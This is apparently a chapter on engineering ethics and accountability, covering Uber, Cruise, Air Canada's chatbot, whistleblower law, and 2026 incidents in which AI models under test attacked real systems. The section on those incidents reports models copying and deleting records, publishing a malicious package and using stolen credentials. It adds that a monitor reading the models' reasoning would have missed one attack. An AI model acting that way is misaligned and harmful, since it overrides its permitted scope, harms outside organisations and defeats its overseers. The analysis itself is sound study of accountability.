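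Uber lost trust and money. It suspended its tests, hired a former NTSB chairman to advise on safety, and left Arizona, where it eliminated about 300 jobs, according to KQED. Many of those jobs were held by backup drivers. Uber sold its self-driving business in December 2020.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had good evidence about an accident involving one of its cars, but got into trouble for how it used that evidence. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

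Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. According to the report, more than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the day after it happened. Staff planned to play the full video at the meeting without describing what it showed. The firm concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept the regulators from seeing all of it. Nobody at Cruise told them what they had missed. The company also left the dragging out of its statement to the press.

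The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver because it considered the cars unsafe and believed Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later faced other penalties.

| Authority | Grounds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Misleading the commission about the crash | $112,500 (2024) |
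| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash reports that omitted the dragging | $1.5 million and closer supervision (September 2024) |
| Department of Justice | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 under an agreement to defer prosecution (November 2024) |

The fines come to about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors spent on Cruise. Losing the permit was a far heavier penalty. Cruise withdrew its cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing costs and competition, so the crash was only part of the reason.

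Quinn Emanuel blamed bad judgment, poor coordination and an adversarial attitude towards government. It didn't find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators, though a law firm working for the company may be inclined towards the gentler explanation. Cruise later admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. Whether or not Cruise meant to deceive, the DMV had licensed cars it couldn't inspect at every moment, and it relied on the company to report when one of them did something dangerous.

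An engineer could conclude that transparency required someone to say "the car dragged her", not just play a video over a bad connection to people who didn't know what to look for. The dragging was also the part of the accident that most directly involved Cruise's own engineering, because the first driver could hardly have caused Cruise's car to pull over.

### An airline and its chatbot

The sums were smaller still in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused to pay because its policy, which the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

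Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

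Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada replied that he could have checked the page the chatbot linked to. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't.

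The decision doesn't bind other courts, and tribunals like this one are designed for small disputes in which people represent themselves. It also doesn't settle what a company must do to take reasonable care, because Air Canada submitted no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Still, it resolves one version of the responsibility gap. Rivers didn't need to ask who wrote the faulty answer, or whether anyone could have foreseen it, because the airline had provided the chatbot to its customers.

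Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot. The hospital chain's agent replied to the nurse and closed her complaint. If its explanation turned out to be false, the chain would bear the same kind of responsibility, but the nurse would have to prove what the agent had told her.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 incident reports began to cover the conduct of AI models. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models under test had broken out of a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and a longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on 9 September. By then the number of known incidents had risen from three to four.

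In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
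| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software, which 15 systems installed; used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

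Anthropic disclosed much that it could have hidden. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing, so they would probably never have found out. It described its own failure to monitor the tests and said it had searched 141,006 runs. It also said it had adopted a "blameless postmortem culture", and it approached the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone. This is close to what the Nordic engineers wanted, though it is easier for a company to take a blameless approach to its own mistakes than for an employee to rely on being treated that way.

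In July, Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to behave as intended. It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The earlier finding that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced them was already a reason for caution in July.

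Researchers tested the first explanation by editing the evidence in the transcript and re-running Mythos 5 from those points. When the evidence showed more clearly that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic therefore diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the task. The Mythos 5 attack also exposed a weakness in oversight that depends on a model's explanations. A monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

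The September assessment also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July account had left out. Staff found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It seems to have been this thorough partly because it expected an outside reader.

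### What outsiders could check

Anthropic did not name the companies its models had entered, and at first it did not name the malicious package either. It released the 1,022-page Mythos 5 transcript but withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Outsiders could therefore test little beyond the traces the package had left in public records.

In *Edition 14* of a newsletter on journalistic research, Hakan (2026) describes how that worked. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents had identified mlflow-ui as the likely package. Hakan, a journalist, checked it against the public download counts and change log. The log showed that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of its publication, whereas Anthropic had said it was available for about an hour. The counts showed 19 downloads through the usual installer that day, which is compatible with 15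 affected systems if some downloaded it twice. The time difference is small and, if anything, Anthropic had made the incident sound worse than it was. Hakan's work was still a check in O'Neill's sense, made by someone with no obligation to Anthropic.

METR can see far more. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it eight weeks, which the two can extend, to read transcripts beyond those of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that similar access had raised questions about how independent such a reviewer can be.

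Confidentiality may limit what an outside review can show readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on evidence readers couldn't see. This is better than silent editing, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't check themselves.

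On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic couldn't have kept the incident quiet, because the institute had its own transcripts.

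OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but the European Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In October it sent both companies formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, although a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, notes that a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

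The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act. The people Bloomberg spoke to thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, a company could have to explain more to regulators about a chatbot's mistake than about a break-in by an unreleased model.

Anthropic has meanwhile made changes that outsiders can at least ask about later. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires test partners to confirm that environments meant to be sealed are sealed, state what is in scope, and monitor runs as they happen. Anthropic also admits in the document that its earlier security work had neglected evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". This is the supply chain problem again, in which a customer has not checked what its supplier built.

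### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident, at OpenAI's invitation, and published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, which was first to report the dismissals, on 1 October, said the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

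OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

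The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it fired him for the way he did it. In their open letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had worked with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's own safety bodies and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to work as they had before.

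Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be largely true if the researchers shared something that a written policy forbade because they thought the evaluator needed it. To decide, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages, and what managers had told Korbak about his role. A company may have good reasons not to publish these, such as security or staff privacy, but secrecy also protects the company if its case is weak.

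In a similar, earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on a safety team. He later said that he had shared a document about safety with outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive. The two disputes suggest that OpenAI's safety researchers and managers have disagreed about what is confidential, though they don't prove that the company punishes dissent.

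### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Details of a weakness can help attackers. A company that can't rely on its staff to follow rules about sensitive material may also share it with fewer of them and invite fewer outside evaluators. But a company that alone decides what is confidential can use the label to hide whatever embarrasses it. NSPE's code gives engineers little guidance for cases where confidentiality conflicts with the duty to warn.

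The philosopher Richard De George set out conditions for going public in a 1981 article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear collisions. He thought an engineer *may* go public if a product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company. She *must* do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

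These conditions protect companies from rash accusations, but they excuse almost everyone from the duty to speak. An engineer seldom has conclusive documents before an accident. Robbie Miller raised his concerns inside Uber, but Herzberg died five days later, before he could have exhausted the internal channels. In the 1990s, the philosopher Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers rarely prevent much harm. He argued that their duty comes from complicity, because they must stop contributing to a serious wrong through their own work. On his view, a Cruise employee who helped prepare the incomplete report would have had a stronger duty to speak than one who only heard about the dragging. That seems right, although it would leave a well-informed bystander with no duty.

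The law mostly asks a narrower question, which is whom an employee may tell without being punished for it.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53), in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose work concerns critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
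| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, broadly defined | Breaches of listed areas of EU law | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone, but only against claims over trade secrets | A suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |

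California law defines a risk as "catastrophic" if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell employees who use it what is being done about their reports. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the EU, an employer that punishes someone after a protected report must likewise show that it had another reason.

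None of the three laws lists private evaluators among the ordinary recipients of protected disclosures. If an OpenAI researcher tells METR something that company policy forbids, California's statute doesn't obviously protect her, however serious the danger, though it might if she told the attorney general the same thing. This gap matters because the people best able to understand a warning about a model's behaviour often work for evaluators like METR. A contract can partly close it, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, so that a researcher at Anthropic needn't guess whether she will lose her job for answering honestly.

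Another gap is harm that breaks no law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism and to let employees report concerns anonymously to independent experts. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released former employees from such agreements after journalists exposed them. California's law addresses part of the complaint because it covers dangers that aren't illegal, but only if they are catastrophic.

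These laws give little help to the engineer who finds that the hiring model penalises career gaps. California's protection for reporting dangers doesn't cover her because nobody will die. In the EU, the high-risk duties for hiring systems don't apply yet, and the directive's list covers data protection but not employment discrimination. She might be able to report a breach of data protection law, and some countries protect more than the directive requires. She would be wise to see a lawyer or her union before sending anything to the nurse.

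### What cases can establish

Case reports are good for showing that something can happen, and how. The Tyler physicist proved that an operator could trigger the overdose, which no survey could have done. The Cruise case shows that a company can have clear video of an accident and still leave its regulator uninformed. In nearly all these cases, the decisive account came from a record its subject didn't control, such as Moffatt's screenshot or PyPI's change log.

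Public cases are poor evidence of how often these problems happen, because many never become public. Moffatt is in the law reports because he had a screenshot and the patience to file a claim over a few hundred dollars. Customers without the evidence or the patience don't appear there. Severe harm attracts investigators, while well-run companies that catch a fault in testing seldom write it up. The famous accidents may also be unusual. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was fairly unusual in involving coding errors, since most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements. An engineering ethics course that taught only the Therac-25 would lead students to look for bugs when they should be checking whether the specification covered hazards such as jaywalking pedestrians.

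Anthropic's July report is a rare exception because it gives the total number of runs. Six of 141,006 runs entered real outside systems, or about one in 23,500. That count was too low, because the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. The runs were also cybersecurity tests, so they reveal little about ordinary use. Under different conditions, the British testers found unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, a rate roughly five thousand times as high.

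Hindsight distorts how people judge accidents. Once they know that an accident happened, the warnings look clearer and the decisions worse. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants judged whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. All of them had the same information about the risk, but only some were told that a flood had followed. About a quarter of those who didn't know the outcome thought the precaution was justified, while more than half of those who knew about the flood thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

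Documents from before an accident help to correct for this, so Miller's email is better evidence against Uber than anything its critics wrote afterwards. Even so, investigators went looking for warnings because Herzberg had died. Suppose a hundred test programmes each receive an alarmed email, and one of them kills somebody. That programme's email will look prophetic, and investigators won't read the other ninety-nine. To judge whether Uber's executives were unusually careless, one would need to know what warnings people at other programmes received and how they responded.
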